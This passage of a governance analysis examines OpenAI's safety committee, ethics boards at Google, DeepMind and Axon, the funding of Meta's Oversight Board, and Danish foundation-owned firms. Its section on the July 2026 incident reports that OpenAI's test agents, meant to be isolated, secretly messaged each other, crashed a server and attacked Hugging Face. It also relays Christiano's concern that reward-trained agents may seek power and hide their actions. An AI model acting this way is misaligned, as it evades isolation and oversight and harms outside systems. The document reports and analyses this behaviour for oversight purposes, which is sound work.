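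Attorneys general may also be tempted not to enforce. According to the California memorandum, OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters there and expand. An attorney general who took OpenAI to court could be blamed for driving away a large employer. Attorneys general also have many other cases. The foundation pays for outside experts when the state reviews a major transaction, but the state must fund and staff day-to-day monitoring of the company itself.

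Voters can replace either official, and a successor may care less about the agreement or want better relations with the company. The memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it alone, but the company and one elected official can end it together. In this sense, part of the commitment problem has moved to the attorneys general.

The commitment problem shrank when it moved to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because OpenAI would have to persuade both to release it from its commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can release OpenAI from his state's agreement but has no power over Delaware's conditions. This is a smaller version of the protection that the European Central Bank gets from its treaty. The protection is weaker if the same pressure works on both officials. For example, a warning that OpenAI could not raise money under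 the existing terms might sway both.

Fried thinks the foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors were in 2023, and that investors may be reluctant to buy shares in a company whose directors can override their interests. He said "it wouldn't surprise me" if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement should it have trouble selling its shares at a good price. The memorandum would not require Bonta or his successor to consult the public before agreeing to a change.

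## How company safety committees have fared

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release, but when the company announced it on May 28, 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also sat on it. Its first job was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards.

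OpenAI formed a new safety committee just after breaking up its best-known safety team. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described Altman as leading a new team with the same responsibilities as the one he had dismantled. Within six months, three of the five employees on the committee had left OpenAI or moved to other work.

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee in August 2024, when Altman was still a member. After finishing its review in September, the committee recommended that the board make it independent. Altman left, and Kolter became chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Peters reported for The Verge that management would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major model, and that the committee could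 now delay a launch.

### What the 2025 agreements added

Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authority his committee already had. If so, they mainly made that authority harder to take away. Until October 2025, the board could have removed it at a single meeting without telling anyone. The memorandum with the California Attorney General now requires the foundation to give the state advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

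The notice requirement has gaps. It sets no minimum number of days, although the foundation must give 21 days' notice of a change of control. It covers changes to the committee's authority but not to its membership or staff, so the foundation's board could replace Kolter with a more agreeable chair without notifying the state, provided the new chair did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution that contains the full list of the committee's powers.

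### From the chief executive's decision to the committee's

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Altman or his delegate then decides whether to release it.

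OpenAI doesn't release a model unless Altman approves it. Even after he approves, the committee can require more safeguards or halt the release, including when the model is below every threshold.

It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. The memorandum describes the committee's authority both as a power to halt releases, which would let a release go ahead by default, and as a right to approve them, which would make the company wait for an answer. The contract that might settle the matter is not public. The difference would matter two weeks before a rival's launch, when a part-time committee might not have had time to study the test results.

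The framework does not help, because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that it doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release. In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and Europe. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking this framework, but it mostly covers models released to outsiders, while the older one also covers models that OpenAI uses internally.

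### Two requests for delay

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had asked for more information before its final review "many other times", which had also held up a model, and that the company had not pushed back. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not name the models or give dates or reasons for the delays.

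This is the best evidence that a safety committee at an AI developer has changed the timing of model releases. Asking for more data may also be the committee's most useful power, since it can delay a release by a week without anyone accusing the company of anything. But it is hard to tell whether OpenAI hasn't pushed back because it accepts the committee's authority or because the committee has never asked for a major sacrifice. A short delay while staff finish a test is much easier to accept than a four-month halt with a rival about to launch.

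The slowdown of OpenAI's Astra model would be a more demanding test if the committee caused it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top danger level in its framework. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026).

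Axios credits the company with the slowdown, and the committee's role is unclear. The episode also showed that the framework set out no safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had promised to write them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for still working them out while Astra was already in development. Gaps like this make the committee's power to halt a model below the thresholds valuable, because someone needs to be able to act when the written rules don't cover a situation.

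### An attack that began before any release

The committee's mandate covers models in development as well as finished ones, so it extended to the tests during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain's timeline, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, includes several points at which someone could have intervened. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later without running its system for monitoring the models' reasoning.

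Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If it did not, it could not have used its legal powers, and a better-worded memorandum would not have helped. OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

Members of the committee have other jobs, and there is no public sign that the foundation has hired anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial about safety research staff. He said the foundation was "a grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." It is reasonable for the company to do the technical work, but if the committee has no analysts of its own, the people whose work it checks also decide most of what it sees.

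### Why Christiano joined

Christiano joined the committee six days after Astra's release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model.

He argues that AI may soon do all AI research, so that each improvement yields more and better automated researchers. Six months of that could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Developers also train their agents to collect as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He joined OpenAI because he thinks it could reduce the danger considerably "if OpenAI rises to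 the occasion," by slowing development where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working toward common standards.

Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify. That standard is sensible, but outsiders can hardly apply it to his committee while its decisions are secret. His appointment still gives the committee a second specialist in AI safety. Because he has said publicly that the danger is acute, it would be awkward for him to stay on quietly if the company overruled him.

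His appointment to OpenAI's committee also took an evaluator away from the government. He still advises the government's AI standards center, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

On October 8, 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety staff the week before, published a letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack.

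In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. They also asked it to avoid designs that make it harder to monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had worked on identifying the cause of this problem in Astra-class models. Finally, they asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

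By their accounts, OpenAI gave Korbak, Balesni and Wang different reasons for firing them. Korbak said he was told it was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email, which she had been given access to for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it hadn't, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

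OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company telling the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI has not described the violations in any detail.

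Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for breaking its rules or for their opinions. A company has good reason to control who sees its security secrets, and OpenAI could have dismissed them for that reason alone. But the researchers wrote that OpenAI was making up its policies for the investigation as it went along. If that is true, they could have broken a rule without knowing it, and dismissing them for it looks severe.

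An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company also said publicly that it remained committed to outside evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee does not seem to have replied in public, although the letter was addressed to it and concerned an investigation it was overseeing.

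Whoever is right, the dismissals could weaken the committee without changing its powers. The committee needs employees to tell it when management's briefing leaves something out, and they are less likely to do so if they fear losing their jobs. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had already described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the dangers of advanced AI.

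### Google, DeepMind and Axon

Other companies' committees had less power, and some did not last nearly as long. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on March 26, 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and give advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. On April 4 Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council, which it said could not work as intended.

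The council was easy to dissolve because it had no contract, had no money of its own and had made no decisions. Employees can support an oversight body, but here they helped bring one down because they objected to its membership.

DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought a much stronger arrangement. Its founders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a nonprofit-style legal structure, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that a council mostly of Google executives would instead review the ethics of DeepMind's work. Google had covered DeepMind's heavy losses and had little reason to give up control of what it was paying for. This resembles Bilbiie's version of the relocation critique, in which the party that would be bound never signs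 the contract.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and body cameras for the police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

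By resigning, the members got the pause they had failed to get by voting. They could embarrass Axon because they were outsiders with their own reputations and were free to explain why they had left. But a member can resign only once, and after June 2022 the people most willing to oppose Axon were no longer there to review its next product.

### The safety teams that OpenAI dissolved

Safety committees depend on the work of employee safety teams, such as OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to new products. Altman and Greg Brockman answered that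 making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy," according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

In October 2024, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Another team, Preparedness, assessed catastrophic risks. Kolter described it in court in May 2026 as one of OpenAI's safety groups, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a report from the trial. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had dissolved the team and given its duties to other groups.

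Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of the first two. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reasonably defends splitting up the third, on the grounds that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that no one acts on, while specialists who sit with the engineers may be able to change the design. But those specialists then report to managers who also want the product finished. The split doesn't change the committee's legal authority, but the committee may have a harder time finding someone whose main job is to warn it about risks.

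| Body | Creator | Power | Who could end it | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board | Recommendations at first; can now halt releases | Foundation's board, with notice to California | Two formal requests for delay | Since May 2024 |
| Outside ethics council | Google | Advice | Google | Abolished after a staff protest | 9 days |
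| Independent legal structure | Proposed by DeepMind's founders | Would have limited Google's control | Google, by refusing | Talks failed | Never existed |
| AI ethics board | Axon | Advice | Axon | Overruled, then nine of twelve members resigned | About 4 years |
| Superalignment team | OpenAI | Research | OpenAI's management | Leaders left; team dissolved | 10 months |
| AGI Readiness team | OpenAI | Advice | OpenAI's management | Dissolved | Until October 2024 |
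| Preparedness team | OpenAI | Risk assessment | OpenAI's management | Dissolved; duties moved | Almost 3 years |

### Abolished, abandoned, short of staff or ignored

These outcomes call for different remedies. Google could abolish its council because no outsider had a say, a problem partly addressed by the notice that OpenAI's foundation must give California. A notice rule would not have kept Axon's advisers from resigning over the company's disregard for their advice, but a binding vote might have. Losing staff is harder to prevent by contract, since researchers are free to quit and managers need to be able to reorganize their teams.

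A company can also skip a review. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified about a version of GPT-4 that was released in India before the company's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted strong precedents in place before the technology became more powerful. Under questioning, she conceded that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

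### The cases that nobody hears about

A failure rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because mass resignations make the news and a committee that gets an engineer to add a safeguard usually doesn't. Kolter's two requests for delay became widely known only because he had to testify in a lawsuit brought by Musk, a competitor. Without that lawsuit, the committee's public record would consist mostly of announcements. Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition is another success that is easy to forget next to the resignations.

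Managers who expect questions from a committee may also change a model before submitting it. A good committee would then rarely have to halt anything, and its record would look much like that of a committee that approves everything. Failures can also stay hidden, since a company has no reason to announce that it skipped a review. The India release also came up in court. So the known cases can show how committees fail, but they are little help in estimating how often.

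### The case for keeping such committees

A committee inside the company can examine a model before it puts anyone else at risk. Its members can read unreleased test results, question the engineers and ask for another experiment, and the company can be frank with them because they have to keep its secrets. Regulators and courts usually get involved after the release, and few of their staff could judge whether a model's safeguards would survive a determined attack. Kolter and Christiano can make that judgment. The foundation argues similarly that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions."

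A committee can also use its judgment in cases a fixed rule doesn't cover, such as the safeguards for Astra, which OpenAI's framework didn't address. Its threat to delay one model for a few weeks is easier to believe than the 2023 board's threat to do without the chief executive, because a short delay doesn't put the whole company at risk and few employees would resign over it. The committee's position would be much weaker if it wanted to delay a model for a year, with billions of dollars of revenue depending on the release and the staff's shares falling in value.

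## What the record of Meta's Oversight Board shows about separate funding

Meta's Oversight Board has its own staff and money and publishes its rulings, whereas OpenAI's safety committee depends on the company for staff and keeps its decisions secret. The Board has the longest public record of any oversight body that a large technology company has created, so it is the best available test of what separate funding protects.

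### How the board is put together

Facebook, as Meta was then called, began with a charter that sets out what the board may decide. In October 2019 it created a trust in Delaware to hold the board's money. Like Anthropic's, it is a purpose trust, a solution that Business Law Today (2019) called "rather creative." The trust owns a small company that signs contracts with the board's members and employs the staff. *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (Facebook, 2019) said the trust would safeguard the board's ability to make independent decisions.

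Meta appoints three to six individual trustees and a financial institution that looks after the money. The individual trustees each earn $200,000 a year, before adjustment for inflation, and manage the company that runs the board with the board's co-chairs.

Meta has no direct say over who sits on the board, which had 20 members in July (Oversight Board, 2026). Members vote on candidates for vacancies, and the trustees then formally appoint or reject the winners. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years. The bylaws published in mid-2025 let the trustees dismiss a member mid-term only for breaking the code of conduct, and never for a ruling (Oversight Board, 2025). So Meta is right to tell its users that it "can't fire board members."

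Meta can dismiss trustees, though. Under the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2026), a trustee's first term lasts two years and each renewed term lasts three. Meta may tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term and for a period at the start of each renewed term. The agreement gives that period as "sixtwelve (612) months," apparently because someone changed six to twelve and left the old figure in. If twelve is correct, Meta can dismiss a trustee during half of each renewed term. It could replace all the trustees this way within a few years, but the new ones would still have to choose members from the board's own candidates.

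| Document | What it covers | Who must agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Trust agreement | The money and the trustees' powers | Trustees and Meta |
| Company agreement | Management of the company that employs the staff | Trustees |
| Charter | The board's authority | A majority of trustees, a majority of board members, and Meta |
| Bylaws on the board's own procedures | Committees, meetings, case review | Two-thirds of board members and the trustees; also Meta, for case review |
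| Bylaws on Meta's duties | Funding, information, carrying out rulings | Meta and the trustees; also two-thirds of board members, if the change would remove an authority the board already has |

Meta can't rewrite any of these documents alone. This is better protection than Anthropic's trust has, since a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. But most important changes need Meta's consent, so Meta can keep the board from taking on new work.

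### What Meta has paid, and what "irrevocable" covers

| Announced | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Initial funding |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year | Three years |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Top-up to last through 2028 |

In 2022 Meta committed $150 million to the Oversight Board over three years, an average of $50 million a year (Axios, *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board*, 2022). By 2024 Meta was promising only $30 million a year, though it could choose to give more, according to Reuters (2026).

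The Oversight Board describes these contributions as irrevocable, meaning Meta can't take back money it has already put into the trust. The trustees can spend that money only on the trust's purpose. If they decide the purpose can no longer be fulfilled, whatever is left goes to organizations that protect free expression, so Meta would get no refund by closing the board.

The trust agreement does not require Meta or anyone else to add to the fund, except for certain insurance premiums. The trustees can recommend that Meta contribute more, but Meta may refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion."

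That gap became important in 2026. Platformer's *Exclusive: Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported in early April that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding significantly that year and signaled more cuts in 2027 and 2028. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* added that Meta had handed over only half of the money for 2028, a year when the total was already smaller than in earlier years. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had committed to fund the board through 2028 and that "nothing has changed."

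On May 28 the board announced another $13 million in funding. heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* describes the amount as a surprise. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the board's operations through 2028. As of December 2026, the board has about two years of funding left and no public promise of more.

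Paying in advance protects a body most just after the payment. When Meta set up the trust, it committed to fund at least six years upfront, so a threat to stop paying would have had little effect for a long time. With two years of funding left, the same threat matters to any employee deciding whether to look for another job. A permanent endowment would solve this, but producing $30 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate would require $750 million, nearly six times Meta's initial contribution.

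Smaller budgets have already affected the staff. The Oversight Board's administration had about 80 people in 2022, according to the trustees' report for that year. Social Media Today later described cuts that would reduce the staff and the number of cases the board could hear, and in April 2026 employees were expecting another round of layoffs. Board members keep their seats when the budget shrinks, but they can do less with fewer researchers and case managers.

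### Binding rulings and optional advice

People who have exhausted Meta's own appeals over a decision about a post can ask the board to review it, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to take and assigns each standard case to a panel of five members. It has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Urgent cases take up to 30 days.

Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so could break the law. It must also check for identical posts in a similar context, but acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity.

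A panel of the board can also attach policy recommendations to a ruling, such as rewriting an unclear rule, and Meta can ask the board for an advisory opinion on a wider policy question. Meta must respond to recommendations publicly within 60 days, but it doesn't have to follow them.

Even the binding rulings have a weak legal basis. In the trust agreement, Meta states only that it "intend[s] to follow" them. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, describes the board as a body that "exists at the whim of its creator" and whose rulings technically bind no one, though it acknowledges that the rulings have real-world effects. Meta has little reason to defy one, because restoring a single post does it almost no harm and a refusal would be public.

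### Who counted, and what they counted

By July 2022, users had sent the board more than a million appeals and it had issued 25 binding decisions, or about one for every 40,000 appeals, according to the board's figures in PetaPixel's *Meta Commits Additional $150 Million to its Oversight Board* (2022). By April 2026, it had published more than 200 decisions. Engadget puts Meta's total payments at more than $280 million, which works out at roughly $1.4 million per decision. This figure overstates the cost of a ruling, since the money also pays for policy work and some of it may be unspent, but it helps explain why critics call the board slow and limited.

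The board often disagrees with Meta. It overturned the company in 14 of the 20 decisions counted in its annual report for 2021. The board looks for difficult and important cases, so this 70% rate doesn't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall.

A less familiar figure from the same report may be a better measure of the board's influence. Meta reviews a post again when the board shortlists it, and in 2021 Meta concluded that it had made a mistake in 51 of 130 shortlisted cases. It corrected these mistakes before any panel had ruled, but it might never have reviewed the posts again without the board. Still, 51 posts is a tiny number on platforms with billions of users, and both counts come from the board itself.

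The board has made hundreds of recommendations, and it also reports that Meta has agreed to at least some changes in response to 75% of them. That figure includes recommendations Meta accepted only in part. In 2022, for example, the board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a program that gives posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removes them. Meta accepted 11 of them (34%) in full and another 15 in part, for a total of 81%.

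Accepting the board's advice also doesn't guarantee that the problem goes away. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of political accounts. Meta had wrongly taken down an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, and had restricted advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during his election campaign. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that the board asked why Meta's cross-check program had not covered these accounts. The board had advised Meta on that program four years earlier.

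### Trump's account in 2021 and the new rules of 2025

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after his supporters attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Two weeks later it referred the decision to the board, which had not yet issued any rulings. In May the board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook could not impose an indefinite penalty that was not in its rules. The board gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, and Meta let Trump return in early 2023.

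The ruling is probably the best evidence for the board's independence. Facebook had wanted someone else to make the final decision, but the board sent the hardest part back. Facebook complied under intense public attention. But even here it controlled some of what the board's members could learn, declining to answer seven of their 46 questions, including some about whether the design of its news feed had made Trump's posts more visible.

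In January 2025 Meta made much larger changes. It ended its fact-checking program in the United States. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* reported that it also dropped hate speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ people. Meta stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and would remove them only if users reported them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly led the push after meeting President-elect Trump. That month Meta also agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his 2021 suspension, which the board had upheld.

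Meta did not consult the board about the new rules. The board at first welcomed a review of fact-checking, but by April its members were much more critical. They complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and outside its regular procedure, TheWrap reported, and that it had published nothing about any prior study of the effects on human rights. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), they asked Meta to examine the effects in countries in crisis and to report every six months on Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that replaced the fact-checkers.

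None of this broke the charter's division of powers as the bylaws describe it. Meta had never promised to ask the board before changing a policy. The board could overturn individual decisions made under the new rules and recommend different rules, but it couldn't stop Meta from changing its policies. Meta wanted the board's involvement in its 2021 decision but not in its 2025 one.

### How a board can keep its money and lose influence

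The trust did protect the members from one obvious form of pressure. After the ruling on Trump, Meta could not dismiss them or take back their budget, and they kept criticizing the company while it was deciding whether to fund them again. In June 2026, days after the new money arrived, they raised "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). The October statement on elections was also blunt. The members' public statements don't clearly show that the need for funding has made them more cautious, but outsiders can't see which criticisms they withheld.

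Meta can reduce the board's importance without silencing its members, because it influences what they review. Users can appeal individual decisions, but only Meta can request an advisory opinion. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for advice on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, a move the board called "disappointing." By April 2026, Platformer's sources said, Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, Messenger and private messages on Instagram from the board's review, and Meta decides whether to add them.

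McCallum expected a government to overrule its central bank or refuse to enforce the bank's contract. Meta instead left the board's trust and charter in place and made its most important decisions outside the board. It risked little because it didn't have to undo either one. Announcing the board's abolition would invite hostile coverage and might upset regulators, but few people notice when a company stops asking for advice.

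People who care about the board also had little power to defend it. Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs and one of the board's strongest supporters inside the company, left in 2025. Many users have had a post restored because of the board, but they are scattered and can't vote on its budget. The board's members can resign, as Axon's advisers did, but a resignation would be less awkward for a company already thinking of ending the arrangement.

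### The case for the board

The board's defenders can point to changes that affected far more people than its 200 or so rulings. The board criticized Meta's policy on manipulated media, and in 2024 Meta changed how it labels images and videos made with AI. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* cites this as an example of Meta following the board's advice. Meta only partly accepted many of the board's cross-check recommendations, but they concerned a program whose workings it had mostly kept private. Meta had asked the board how to balance consistent rules against the program's flexibility.

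Meta continued to consult the board after January 2025. It sought advice on extending Community Notes beyond the United States, this time before making the change. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reports that the board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, but warned of the risks and cautioned against ending partnerships with fact-checkers abroad.

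Stephen Neal, who chaired the trustees in 2022, called Meta's payment that year "a vote of confidence" in the board's work. The payment would be stronger evidence of independence if Meta had been required to make it, but the company has kept funding a group that regularly embarrasses it. Carozza notes that other companies have not accepted this kind of public scrutiny. It may be fair to compare Meta with those companies, where a user who loses an appeal usually has nowhere else to go and outsiders learn much less about how the rules work.

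### From posts to AI models

The board's compliance record is weak evidence of whether an AI developer would obey an order to halt a model. Obeying a ruling on one post costs Meta almost nothing, while halting a model could cost a developer billions of dollars. Meta's decision to rewrite its rules in 2025 is a closer comparison because it affected the whole business, and Meta made that decision without involving the board.

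Timing is another difference. The board mostly reviews posts after people have seen them, and Meta can act in the meantime. If a developer has two weeks before a rival's release, even the board's 30-day urgent procedure would be too slow. Meta can also usually reverse a wrong decision about a post, but a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

However, outsiders can check the board's work much more easily than a safety committee's. Anyone can read a board ruling and its reasoning, and often see whether the post is still up. A safety committee may rely on evidence that is harder to share, such as instructions for a cyberattack or a company's trade secrets. It could still publish how many delays it requested and how the company responded, which is more than OpenAI's committee has done voluntarily.

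The Oversight Board already deals with AI when it appears on Meta's platforms. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. But the ruling concerned a post rather than an AI model.

The Oversight Board's members would like it to have a wider role. Board member Suzanne Nossel has argued that Anthropic's Claude needs the kind of oversight the board provides for Meta, and some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with the board. In the fall of 2025, the board began asking Meta to approve the necessary changes to its legal documents. In April 2026, Engadget reported that Meta had not said whether it would approve them.

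Meta has reasons to hesitate, since the board's members have spent years learning how its systems work and some of the companies they might advise are now its competitors. Still, Meta had readily agreed to amendments when the trust wanted to fund a separate organization for settling content disputes in Europe. The trust's purpose is also limited to "content governance on one or more online platforms," which might cover a chatbot's answers but would be a strange basis for deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

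The board can do research without new powers. In July 2026 it published a study of models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. According to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026), the models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones. The study was the board's first research of its own outside social media, and Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that Meta had "no role" in it. The trust's money let the members examine their funder's model alongside its rivals' without asking permission, but none of the five companies has to act on the findings.

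## What studies of mission-controlled companies outside AI have found

Meta's Oversight Board took its first cases in 2020, and Anthropic's trust has had its present form since 2023. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since 1882. Companies like Carlsberg provide decades of evidence, which no AI developer can yet do, but most of the foundations that control them have made a different kind of promise from those of AI developers.

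### How industrial foundations work

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that holds a controlling stake in an ordinary business. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes the arrangement as a combination of philanthropy and business common in Northern Europe, particularly Denmark. A company's founder usually sets up the foundation late in life and gives it the controlling shares. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk, and 70% of the country's stock market value.

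A foundation's directors generally choose their own successors, although the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of Carlsberg's foundation. Foundation directors get a fixed fee, averaging a little over $13,000 a year, and no stock. Other shareholders can't vote them out, and nobody can buy the company without their consent. Anthropic's trustees are in a similar position, except that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust. Simple economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly, because the people in charge lose almost nothing if profits fall.

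### How profitable the companies are

The prediction seems to be wrong, at least in Denmark. Between 1982 and 2008, foundation-owned companies there earned about the same return on equity as family-owned and widely held ones, and their earnings were steadier.

Hansmann and Thomsen give several reasons for caution. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms and take them off the stock exchange, which removes them from the comparison, whereas foundations generally refuse to sell. A foundation-owned company that is short of capital may also make only its best investments, which raises its average return but not necessarily its total profit. Smaller foundation-owned companies also tend to do worse than their peers. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany*, which matches foundation-owned companies with similar family firms, finds their financial performance "somewhat weak."

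Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another, using data from 2003 to 2008. They scored each foundation on six yes-or-no features that might lead its directors to judge the company as a detached owner would. For example, a foundation got one point if it had its own office address and another if no more than two of its directors also sat on the company's board. Companies whose foundations scored higher earned a higher return on assets. Each extra point was associated with 1.6 times the odds that the company replaced its chief executive in a given year, and this link was probably stronger when profits were poor.

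The OpenAI Foundation would not get the Danish study's point for separate boards, since most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The study's result is a mild argument against that overlap, but the evidence for separate boards alone is weaker than the evidence for the whole score. The study measured profits, which directors who sit on both OpenAI boards are unlikely to neglect.

### How long they last

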